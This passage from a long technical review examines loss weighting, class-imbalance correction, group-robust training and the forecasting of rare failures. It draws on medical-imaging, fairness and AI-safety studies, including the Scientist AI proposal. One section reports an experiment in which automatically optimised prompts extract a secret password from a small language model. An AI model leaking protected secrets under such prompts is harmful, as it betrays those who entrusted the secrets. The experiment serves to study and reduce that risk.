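Shuffling a Predictor leaves its total loss unchanged when the weights are invariant and the loss depends only on the Predictor's probability and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this kind of coverage automatically makes training consequence-invariant in their formal sense. But their definition also applies to the update steps. A neural network represents "east" and "west" as different words that appear in different training sentences, so an update might treat them differently even if the objective does not. They acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from a model's behaviour, and that its relation to the informal ban on consequence-based signals needs more study.

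The ban also affects how a developer could respond to an accident. A carmaker can give more weight to the situations that led to a crash. In the Scientist AI design, the developer may include the consequences of deployed answers in a later training run only as ordinary observations, and may not use them to select among Predictors. It is unclear whether the developer could also increase the weight of related queries in that run.

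### Criticism and missing experiments

Published criticism seems to address the Scientist AI proposal as a whole rather than this requirement. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post that predates the formal paper, argues that the proposal doesn't adequately address the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. The formal paper answers several general objections, including doubts about approximate posteriors. For these, it recommends conservative margins and withholding predictions when uncertainty is high. These measures help when the Predictor's uncertainty is visible, but a confident underestimate of harm would not trigger them.

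Bengio and colleagues report no experiment on query weights, and LawZero acknowledges that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. A first test could use an artificial world small enough for researchers to compute the exact posterior. They could train Predictors that differ only in τ (5% or 50%), then compare average losses and worst underestimates of harm, including on safety queries deliberately left unmarked. To test the loss-band argument, Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

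## Experiments with asymmetric error costs

Researchers have tested unequal error costs in medicine, where missing a disease is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Some developers build this difference into the loss through outcome weighting, where each case's weight depends on its diagnosis. *Estimating Uncertainty and Interpretability in Deep Learning for Coronavirus (COVID-19) Detection* (2020), for example, describes a chest X-ray classifier that gave COVID-19 cases a weight of 50 and every other class a weight of 1 or 2. The main alternative is ex post adjustment, which means training without weights and then applying the error costs to the model's probabilities. Both methods lead to the same decisions when the model fits perfectly, but real models fit imperfectly, and most of the published comparisons favour ex post adjustment.

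### Pneumonia, cats and maple trees

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Misaligned by Design*. They tested the "aligned learning premise", the assumption that a model performs best under the user's error costs when it is trained on those costs.

Their main dataset was ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for fourteen diseases. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label, counting "no finding" as a label, and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. The model was a 121-layer convolutional network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. They trained one version with a weight on pneumonia 99 times the weight on any other class, and another with equal weights. They then converted the second version's probabilities with the many-class form of the odds formula,

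p_k = w_k q_k / Σ w_j q_j,

where q_k is the model's probability for class k and w_k is the weight of that class.

Autor and colleagues trained each version five times for 40 epochs. They scored both versions on the test images by the 99:1 weighted loss, which is the loss that weighted training tries to minimize. Ex post adjustment gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training at every epoch and in every run.

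They repeated the comparison with three other diseases and with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For the photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and put the 99:1 weight on the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table gives the lowest test loss that each method reached during training, averaged over five runs.

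| Heavily weighted class | Share of training images | Loss with weighted training | Loss with ex post adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
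| Maple tree | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Except for infiltration, the worst run with ex post adjustment outperformed the best run with weighted training. Ex post adjustment also did better, by 3.7%, when the X-ray weights were inversely proportional to class frequency.

Selecting the epoch with the best test score inflates both methods' results, but it can't explain the pneumonia result, because the two methods ranked in the same order at every epoch. A more serious weakness is that the test set would contain only about 55 pneumonia cases, and training the network five times does not add any.

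The effect on decisions was also smaller than the effect on probabilities. Autor and colleagues measured decisions with a score that gives weighted credit for each correct classification. With ex post adjustment, the score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but only from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, and it did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. They had expected this because a probability can improve a lot without changing how an image is classified.

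### Choosing an answer and telling cases apart

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing classification into two tasks, learning to sort X-rays into groups with different probabilities of pneumonia and choosing an output for each group. Heavy weights on pneumonia cases correct the choice by pushing the outputs towards pneumonia. But once most outputs are close to 100%, better information about an X-ray hardly changes them, so it does little to reduce the loss. If the loss counted only pneumonia cases, a model could do perfectly by answering "pneumonia" every time, without learning anything from the images.

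Upweighting pneumonia cases can reduce the relative benefit of learning to separate higher-risk X-rays from lower-risk ones. Suppose that half the X-rays in a group show pneumonia, and that further training would let a model split the group into two equal halves with pneumonia rates of 30% and 70%. With equal weights, the best prediction for the whole group is 50%, and splitting it lowers the average log loss by 12%, from 0.693 to 0.611. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best prediction is 99% for the whole group, and 97.7% and 99.6% for the two halves. Splitting the group then lowers the weighted loss by only 6%, from 2.80 to 2.63. Percentages are the fair comparison because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the absolute loss, but a developer can offset the effect on training by shrinking the training steps to match.

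The gain does not shrink everywhere, however:

| Rate in the group | Rates after dividing it | Loss reduction, equal weights | Loss reduction, 99:1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% and 70% | 12% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

In a group where only 1% have pneumonia, the weights double the gain from better information. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting increases the marginal value of learning at extreme probabilities. Only 0.3% of their training images show pneumonia, so training begins in the range where the weights should help, which fits poorly with their explanation.

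The number of classes may explain Autor and colleagues' result. A 99:1 weight on pneumonia also reduces the gain from telling the other diseases apart, and what a network learns about those diseases may help it recognise pneumonia. Autor and colleagues expect the distortion to grow with the complexity of the task. They report that an earlier study by three of them, *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), found only small effects when the network had two possible answers, pneumonia or not.

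Noise is another possible explanation. The training set had about 64,000 images, of which roughly 190 showed pneumonia. Giving those a weight of 99 reduces the effective sample size to about 3,500, and a noisier fit would also raise the test loss. Autor and colleagues consider a version of this idea from classical statistics, in which unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is the same everywhere. They object that the unweighted model should then have beaten the weighted model even without ex post adjustment, but it did worse.

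That objection is weak. An unadjusted model predicts 1% where the weighted loss favours 50%, so it would score badly however precise it was. The models' precision can be compared only after the adjustment, and the unweighted model scored better then. The experiment is therefore better evidence for ex post adjustment than for the theory about learning. Repeating it with many more pneumonia images could help separate the explanations, because more data should reduce the noise.

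### Calibration in clinical risk models

Clinical researchers have studied a similar practice called class-imbalance correction. When few patients have a disease, developers often rebalance the training data until half the patients in it have the disease. They may discard patients without the disease (undersampling), repeat patients with it (oversampling), or create artificial patients by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). On average, oversampling has the same effect as giving patients with the disease more weight in training.

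The resulting model's discrimination and calibration both matter. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A model can rank patients well while overestimating everyone's risk.

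van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regressions, with and without a penalty, to the woman's age and two features of the tumour. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 whatever they did to the data. Without correction, the predicted risks were about right on average. After correction, the predicted odds of cancer were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high.

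The odds formula predicts almost exactly this. The training set had 2,177 benign tumours and 518 malignant ones, so balancing the two classes should multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by 4.2.

Rebalancing the data improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model flags. With a threshold of 50%, the standard regression on unbalanced data flagged only 31% of cancers. But lowering its threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as rebalancing. Both approaches flagged 69% to 75% of cancers and correctly cleared 74% to 78% of benign tumours. Surgeons who relied on the rebalanced models' inflated risk estimates would refer too many women. If they operated on everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, using these models would be worse than operating on nobody, given the trade-off between missed cancers and unnecessary operations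 that a 30% threshold implies.

The researchers then simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with outcome rates from 1% to 30%. No correction raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. At an outcome rate of 1%, the corrected models typically overestimated the odds by a factor of 90 or more. Recalibrating the models by adding a constant to the log-odds removed the overestimate in all but one scenario, where undersampling had left about 50 patients to fit 24 predictors. But recalibrating only returns the model to where it would have been without the correction.

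More flexible models than logistic regression might respond differently. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) simulated 18 scenarios with methods that included random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees. Models without a correction were always calibrated at least as well as corrected models, and recalibration did not always fix the corrected ones. This is unsurprising because the recalibration also only added a constant to the log-odds, which can't correct risks that are too extreme in both directions.

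Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the evidence to real data from 605,842 patients in ten datasets, using eight types of model. They measured prediction error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. One task was to find undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, which 4% of participants had. Oversampling left the AUROC of a boosted-tree model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting 4% for everyone would have scored 0.038. Across all tasks, the median increase in the Brier score was between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method.

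These three studies resampled the data rather than weighting the loss, but weighted losses have caused similar problems in practice. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model that gave deaths 124 times the weight of other outcomes. By the odds formula, such a model would predict a 50% risk when the true risk was 1 in 125. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports that class weights made its model's probabilities too extreme. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.057 to 0.049, but the highest predicted risks remained inaccurate.

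### Cases where weighting did better

Weighting errors by their costs during training sometimes works better than accounting for the costs only afterwards, in the decision rule. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) compared the two approaches using logistic regression. The cost-weighted version had the lower average loss, and its advantage grew as the costs became more unequal.

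Misspecification could explain this. With costs of 99 to 1, the decision threshold is a risk of 1%. Ordinary log loss penalises a small error in log-odds about 25 times less at a true risk of 1% than at 50%. With a weight of 99 on positive cases, the penalty is the same at both. A model that is too simple to be accurate everywhere will therefore fit more closely around the 1% threshold. Ex post adjustment can't do this, because it moves the threshold only after the model is fitted.

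Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain in discrimination. Undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91. The developers had more than 3.6 million measurements, so they could discard most of the normal ones and still have enough data. However, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and another ranking measure, which focuses on how many flagged cases are real, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

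Ex post adjustment relies on well-calibrated probabilities, which the same forest did not produce. Even without resampling, its calibration slope was 0.11, where 1 is ideal, so its probabilities were far too extreme. Applying a 1% threshold to them would not give the right decisions for the error costs. A developer who trains without weights may therefore have to recalibrate the probabilities before applying a threshold.

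Evidence from a mental-health study in Indian informal settlements is harder to interpret. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* compared boosted trees with and without class weights on three outcomes. For poor wellbeing, weighting raised the share of flagged people who had the problem from 48% to 60%, and sensitivity fell slightly. Results for anxiety improved a little, while for insomnia that share fell from 81% to 74%. The AUROC hardly changed, so the weights probably did little more than move the point at which the model flagged someone, which a new threshold could also have done. The drop in sensitivity for poor wellbeing and anxiety is also odd, because upweighting positive cases should normally raise sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

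### Applying the costs in practice

When the error costs are known, a designer has good reason to start with an unweighted model. The designer can check its probabilities on held-out data, recalibrate them if necessary, and then set the threshold from the costs. Autor and colleagues tested only two kinds of task and one main weight ratio, so a designer should still train a weighted model for comparison, especially when the model is simple or the threshold is extreme. The comparison is fair only if both models use the same costs and each has a suitable threshold. If both used a 50% threshold, the weighted model would look better at finding rare cases even if it had learned nothing extra.

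Upweighting the rare class and also lowering the decision threshold can count the same error costs twice. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* trains with balanced class weights and lowers the default threshold from 50% to 30% to avoid missing infections. If 10% of cultures were positive, the weights would multiply the odds by 9, and an output of 30% would correspond to a true risk of about 4.5%. That may be a sensible threshold, and the paper recommends choosing the threshold on local data, but a doctor who read the output as a 30% risk would greatly overestimate the chance of infection.

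None of these experiments tested input weighting. It doesn't inflate the best prediction or, at any given input, change the percentage gain from better information. The argument about choosing and learning is therefore no reason to expect the same harm from input weighting, although uneven weights still make the fit noisier.

Ex post adjustment can't replace input weighting either. A lower threshold makes the car brake at a smaller predicted risk, but if the model assigns the same risk to a child about to step off the kerb as to an empty pavement, the car will brake for both or for neither. Training on more examples of children at kerbs might help the model distinguish the two. Giving the existing examples a higher weight might also help if the network has limited capacity or training time. The developer would then need to check how much accuracy the model had lost on other inputs. Autor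 and colleagues report only overall scores for each weighting scheme, so their results don't show whether diagnoses of the less heavily weighted diseases got worse.

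## Experiments that upweight groups, and the subgroups they miss

Research on fairness and robustness gives better evidence of how much upweighting some inputs reduces accuracy on others, because its benchmarks divide the data into predefined groups and researchers usually report both average and worst-group accuracy. If the upweighted group stands for the safety-critical inputs, the two figures together show roughly how much accuracy the other inputs lose. The main weakness is that the benchmarks cover only groups that somebody thought to define.

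### The benchmark tasks

In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds that researchers have pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and the smallest group consists of sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence.

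These groups combine a feature of the input with the true answer, so weighting them is partly outcome weighting. About 2% of the men in the CelebA training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women. Giving all four groups equal total weight multiplies the odds of "blond" by about 48 for men and 3 for women. If a man's hair colour is hard to see, the weighted model should be much more likely to call it blond. Some of the accuracy lost through weighting on these benchmarks may be due to this shift in the odds rather than to poorer recognition. Adjusting the model's outputs after training could reverse the shift.

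### Training on the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights sum to 1. At each step it draws an example from one of the groups and updates that group's weight by

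q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss),

where η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and takes a gradient step on the example's loss multiplied by q_g.

Suppose the two groups start with equal weights, pedestrian moments have a loss of 1.1, ordinary moments have a loss of 0.1, and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, pedestrian moments have 2.7 times the weight of ordinary ones. After 50 draws from each, the ratio would be about 150 if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the pedestrian loss falls as the model learns, and the ratio stops growing once the losses are equal.

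Fixed weights can't always reproduce this result. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but neural networks don't have convex losses. In a counterexample with two data points and one parameter, a compromise parameter value keeps the larger of the two losses at 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the losses gives a value where one of them is 1.0.

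Group DRO also needed strong regularisation. With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, and worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with or without group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large parameters 1,000 times as strong for CelebA and 10,000 times as strong for Waterbirds, so that the networks could no longer fit all the training examples. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, while equally weighted networks with the same penalties reached 37.8% and 21.3%. Compared with those networks, group DRO's average accuracy was 2.3 points lower on CelebA and 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the stronger penalties.

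They also compared both methods with ordinary upweighting, in which each group was equally likely to supply the next training example. They chose the penalty and stopping point separately for each method:

| Benchmark | Test accuracy | Equal weights | Upweighted groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
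| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, upweighting raised accuracy on the worst group by 35 points and lowered average accuracy by two points, but the worst group is tiny. If the test photographs have the same mix of groups as the training ones, and blond men are the worst group for both models, upweighting would prevent about 300 errors on blond men per 100,000 photographs and cause about 2,300 additional errors on everyone else. The error rate outside the worst group would rise from 4.7% to 7.0%. If the harm from errors were the only consideration, an error on a blond man would have to be nearly eight times as harmful as any other to justify upweighting.

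On MultiNLI, upweighting lowered average accuracy and did not help the worst group, whose accuracy fell by 1.6 points, within the margin of error. Sagawa and colleagues think upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoided this because it reduces a group's weight when the group becomes easy.

### A better-tuned unweighted model

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found much smaller benefits from weighting. They used the same three benchmarks plus CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. For each method and benchmark, they tried 50 combinations of settings such as learning rate, batch size and penalty strength, with five runs of each, and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

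| Worst-group test accuracy | Equal weights | Balanced sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 69.9% |

The equally weighted CelebA model scored 32 points higher here than in the 2019 experiments, so balanced sampling improved worst-group accuracy by less than 5 points instead of 35. On Waterbirds, it improved worst-group accuracy by 2 points instead of 24. That gain could be noise, because the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 4 points for these models. Weighting clearly helped on CivilComments, and group DRO clearly helped on MultiNLI.

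Much of the apparent benefit of weighting in the earlier study may therefore have come from comparing the weighted model with a poorly tuned one. A developer would make the same mistake by spending weeks tuning a weighted collision predictor and then comparing it with a single unweighted copy trained with default settings.

Group labels were more useful for choosing a model than for training one. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points with equal weights and 17.2 points with balanced sampling. This is encouraging for developers who have group labels for only a small validation set. However, selecting for the worst group may lower accuracy on other groups, and Idrissi and colleagues don't report the average test accuracy that would show by how much.

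### Levelling down

Some methods narrow the gap between groups by reducing performance for the better-off group, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that the disadvantaged group can lose accuracy too. They tested several fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups, and compared each method with an unmodified model of the same design. They averaged the results over 13 labels, such as eyeglasses, bangs and smiling.

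| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 93.66% → 93.35% | 89.52% → 89.06% | 15.2 → 7.7 points |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.46% → 94.42% | 90.14% → 87.86% | 12.5 → 3.8 points |
| Targeted synthetic images | 94.46% → 94.44% | 90.14% → 90.36% | 12.5 → 14.3 points |

The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, was measured for each trait. Weighting halved the gap in this rate between the groups, a large improvement by a standard fairness measure, but accuracy fell in both groups. The penalty improved the fairness measure even more but lowered the worse-performing group's accuracy by more than two points.

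The evidence that weighting itself does harm is more mixed than it looks from the accuracy figures. The falls in accuracy were less than half a point, and Zietlow and colleagues give no error bars for them. In the group with the lower true positive rate, the rate rose from 57.1% to 59.7%, so the weighted model missed fewer traits there. A hospital might accept more false alarms in return. But in the group with the higher rate, it fell from 72.3% to 67.4%, a substantial loss for people outside the target group.

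Zietlow and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing each group's error into label noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because the model can't fit the pattern, and variance is the error that comes from training on one limited sample instead of another. A large network can fit its whole training set, so noise and bias almost disappear and the gap between groups is mostly a gap in variance. Balancing the training losses does little to reduce variance, but more varied examples do reduce it, so Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic photographs and advise developers to collect more real data for the worst-performing group.

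A fairness measure can improve even if the classifier doesn't, since a classifier that answers at random has the same true positive rate in both groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to enforcing equality while otherwise maximising accuracy. If a developer can't easily raise the worse group's rate, they can satisfy the constraint by lowering the better group's rate. Upweighting pedestrian moments doesn't create this incentive, because the collision predictor doesn't have to be equally accurate on pedestrian moments and empty roads. The incentive does arise if the developer adjusts the weights until the two error rates match.

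Zietlow and colleagues found a trade-off when they defined four groups by sex and true label. With about 160,000 training images, adding synthetic images targeted at the worst group raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Adding synthetic images without targeting changed neither figure by more than about 0.1 points. Outcome weighting should produce a similar trade-off, because it changes the best answer for ambiguous images. When the groups were men and women, untargeted synthetic images raised accuracy for both.

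### Weighting only the final layer

One response to the harm is last-layer retraining. The developer first trains the whole network, weighting all examples equally, then freezes the earlier layers, which turn each picture into features, and refits only the final layer with upweighting.

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) compared several ways of sampling training data in which some classes are common and many are rare. It trained the features and classifier either together or in separate stages. Ordinary sampling, where every example is equally likely, produced the features that generalised best. Rebalancing helped when it came afterwards, either by retraining the classifier with classes sampled equally or by rescaling its parameters with one adjustable number.

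Two later papers accept this finding. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, says random sampling is, surprisingly, the best strategy for learning features in two-stage training, and reports that adjusting the classifier significantly improves recognition. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) cites two studies in which applying balancing or reweighting to the whole network harmed the features. It also describes a later objection that the frozen features and the rebalanced classifier may no longer match because they learned from different distributions. The proposed remedy is to change the network's batch normalisation.

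*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) claims that retraining only the final layer is enough to make a network robust to misleading cues. If this is right, a network that relies on the background to identify a bird may still have learned useful features of the bird itself. The choice of weights still matters, since tuning them improved results in most of the last-layer comparisons by Holstege and colleagues.

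For the collision predictor, this approach would preserve the features that the network uses on ordinary roads. It would also provide an unweighted model for comparison with almost no extra training, since the developer could keep the original final layer and compare the two on any slice of the data. But the new final layer can still lose accuracy on ordinary roads as it gains accuracy near pedestrians. If the frozen features don't distinguish a cyclist emerging from behind a lorry, retraining the final layer with weights can't add that distinction. The long-tailed experiments weighted examples by outcome, by rebalancing classes, so they are only indirect evidence about weighting by input.

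### Subgroups that nobody defined

All of these methods need someone to choose the groups, at least for validation, and that choice can miss subgroups. Medical labels, for example, are usually coarse. One diagnosis may cover several visual patterns, some rare and some more dangerous than others, and a model can handle the common pattern well while failing on the others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that this problem can cause performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

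The study looked for such subsets in three ways. Schema completion adds the missing subcategories to the labels before testing. Error auditing looks for patterns among the model's mistakes, and algorithmic measurement searches for clusters in the data automatically. Simple unsupervised methods, which need no labels for the subsets, helped find the effects. These methods matter for safety because labelling every subcategory in advance requires already knowing which ones are dangerous.

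Available records may not identify the right subsets either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging often follow technical, anatomical or demographic divisions, and that shortcuts such as site-specific artefacts can cause these failures. The divisions do not always match the information developers have about each image. Finding the right groups is therefore a large part of the problem, and Group DRO and related methods skip it when they start from known or approximable groups.

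Suppose wheelchair users account for 5% of pedestrian moments in the collision example. A predictor that is right in 97% of the other pedestrian moments but only 57% of those with wheelchair users is still right in 95% of pedestrian moments overall. If the developer multiplies the weight of every pedestrian moment by 50, wheelchair users still make up 5% of the group's total weight. Group DRO has the same limitation, because it responds to the average loss of the whole group. The subgroup may benefit from better features for pedestrians in general, but the objective does not correct for its rarity within the group.

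Sagawa and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by giving group DRO imperfect groups. On CelebA, they replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant traits, such as smiling and eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with equal weights. Group DRO therefore kept most of its benefit with approximate groups. But wearing lipstick is closely related to sex, so the result is weak evidence that the method would help with dangers unrelated to any recorded trait.

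### Failures missing from the test set

Hidden dangers also distort forecasts of how often a model will fail. A company might test a model on a few hundred tasks before releasing it to perform millions, so it has to estimate failures worse than any it saw in testing. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows when a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2025 underestimates the danger.

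The method gives each test task a risk score and looks only at the highest scores, usually the top ten. Let S(τ) be the fraction of tasks with a score above τ. The method fits a straight line

ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

to those scores and extends it to rarer events. The forecast for the score that one task in n exceeds is

−(ln n + b) / a.

Suppose one task in 10 scores above 2 and one in 100 scores above 4. Every two points makes a score ten times rarer, so the forecast for one task in 10,000 is 8. Now suppose one task in 1,000 belongs to an unusual type that always scores 15. A test set of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 10,000 tasks would include about ten. The forecast would still be about 8, but the worst score in deployment would be at least 15.

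Schwarzer and Niekum express the forecast error, meaning the predicted worst score minus the actual one, as

T + C − G + remainder.

The rank term T comes from estimating a line from a few extreme scores. It is positive on average for almost any practical choice of test size and deployment size, so the forecast is usually too high, which is the safe direction. The curvature term C reflects how far the tail departs from a straight line. It raises the forecast when extreme scores become rare faster than the line implies, and lowers it when they become rare more slowly. The occupancy term G applies when a rare, high-risk type of task is missing from the test set but present in deployment. It lowers the forecast, sometimes by more than T raises it.

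Upweighting known dangers can widen this gap. If better training near pedestrians lowered all the visible scores in the example by 2, the forecast would fall from 8 to 6. The unusual tasks would still score 15, so the shortfall would grow from 7 to 9 even though upweighting had made no score worse. A company that relied on the forecast might then release the model more widely.

### Training a model to fail predictably

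Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a pool of tasks into a small "fit" set and a larger "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set, and minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors, which they call the forecastability loss. The sum gives equal weight to each order of magnitude in deployment size. They draw a new split at every step because, with a fixed split, the model learned to raise its scores on the fit tasks and leave the deployment tasks unchanged.

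The loss alone doesn't make a model safer. In an illustrative run, a language model had to keep a password secret. On the worst prompt, the forecast probability of a leak was about 35%, while the actual probability was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. As in levelling down, the gap closed because performance got worse. For the main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any gradient that would raise the risk on a task, and added a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour or losing performance on its main task.

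The main password experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, with 33 passwords for training and 7 for testing. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that an automated search had optimised to extract the password, so a fit set of 44 prompts contained 0.14 such prompts on average, and a deployment set of 891 contained about three. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold. Ordinary fine-tuning to minimise leaks, correcting the forecasts afterwards, and combining the two each reduced it by less than 20-fold.

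Ordinary fine-tuning and forecastability training both made leaks on the worst test prompt about 10^40 times less likely. But ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated chat prompts over 100 times as much as forecastability training did, by a standard measure of divergence. This suggests that a developer can improve a model's behavior in rare cases while changing it little elsewhere. However, ordinary fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps and forecastability training for 200, so the number of updates may explain part of the difference.

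In a second experiment, a model had to cross small grids, about 0.15% of which were full of traps. Forecastability training cut the worst-case shortfall from the best possible score by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also improved average performance on the original training tasks slightly more. Forecastability training reduced forecast error 14-fold and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it 15-fold, but after a simple correction the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

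Neither experiment shows that the method can handle an unknown danger. The optimised prompts and the trap-filled grids were rare in each fit set, but the researchers had put them in the training pool. A developer who had never thought of such prompts would have had none to include. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that their rare cases were synthetic and their models small, and leave naturally occurring failures to future work.

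### Which blind spots the weights caused

Hidden stratification can arise without any weighting, so blaming the weights for a blind spot requires a comparison with an unweighted twin. The studies differ in how close they come to that test:

| Study | Unweighted comparison | Results beyond the target group | Search for unmarked subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Same settings in some tests, separate tuning in others | Average accuracy | Imperfect groups only |
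| Idrissi and colleagues | Separately tuned | None | None |
| Zietlow and colleagues | Matched baseline for each method | Accuracy in both groups | None |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Original model and ordinary fine-tuning | Unrelated prompts or original tasks | Known rare cases only |

In the imperfect-group experiment, the equally weighted model already performed poorly on the original groups, so group DRO fixed most of an existing weakness. The drops in average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are more likely to have been caused by upweighting, since the equally weighted models did better there. Even this is uncertain, because the models were tuned separately and may also have differed in penalty strength and training time.

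These drops in accuracy also do not establish that the weights created blind spots, because the studies by Sagawa, Idrissi and Zietlow report accuracy but not whether the models were confident when they were wrong. None of the studies tested for a small, unmarked subgroup that the unweighted model handled well and the weighted model got wrong.

CelebA would allow a direct test because it has annotations for many traits besides hair colour and sex. Researchers could upweight blond men, train several weighted and unweighted models with equal tuning, and compare their errors and confidence scores on people with hats, glasses or other traits not used in the weighting. If the weighted models were consistently less accurate on a subgroup but their confidence scores were just as high, the weighting would have created a blind spot.

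## Weather forecasts, driving models and world models

Weather forecasting gives some of the clearest practical evidence on upweighting, because stations record both calm days and storms, and forecasters can score the same model on each. The evidence from driving is weaker, partly because collisions are rare. Developers also often add dangerous examples and change the weights at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

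### Why scoring only the extremes misleads

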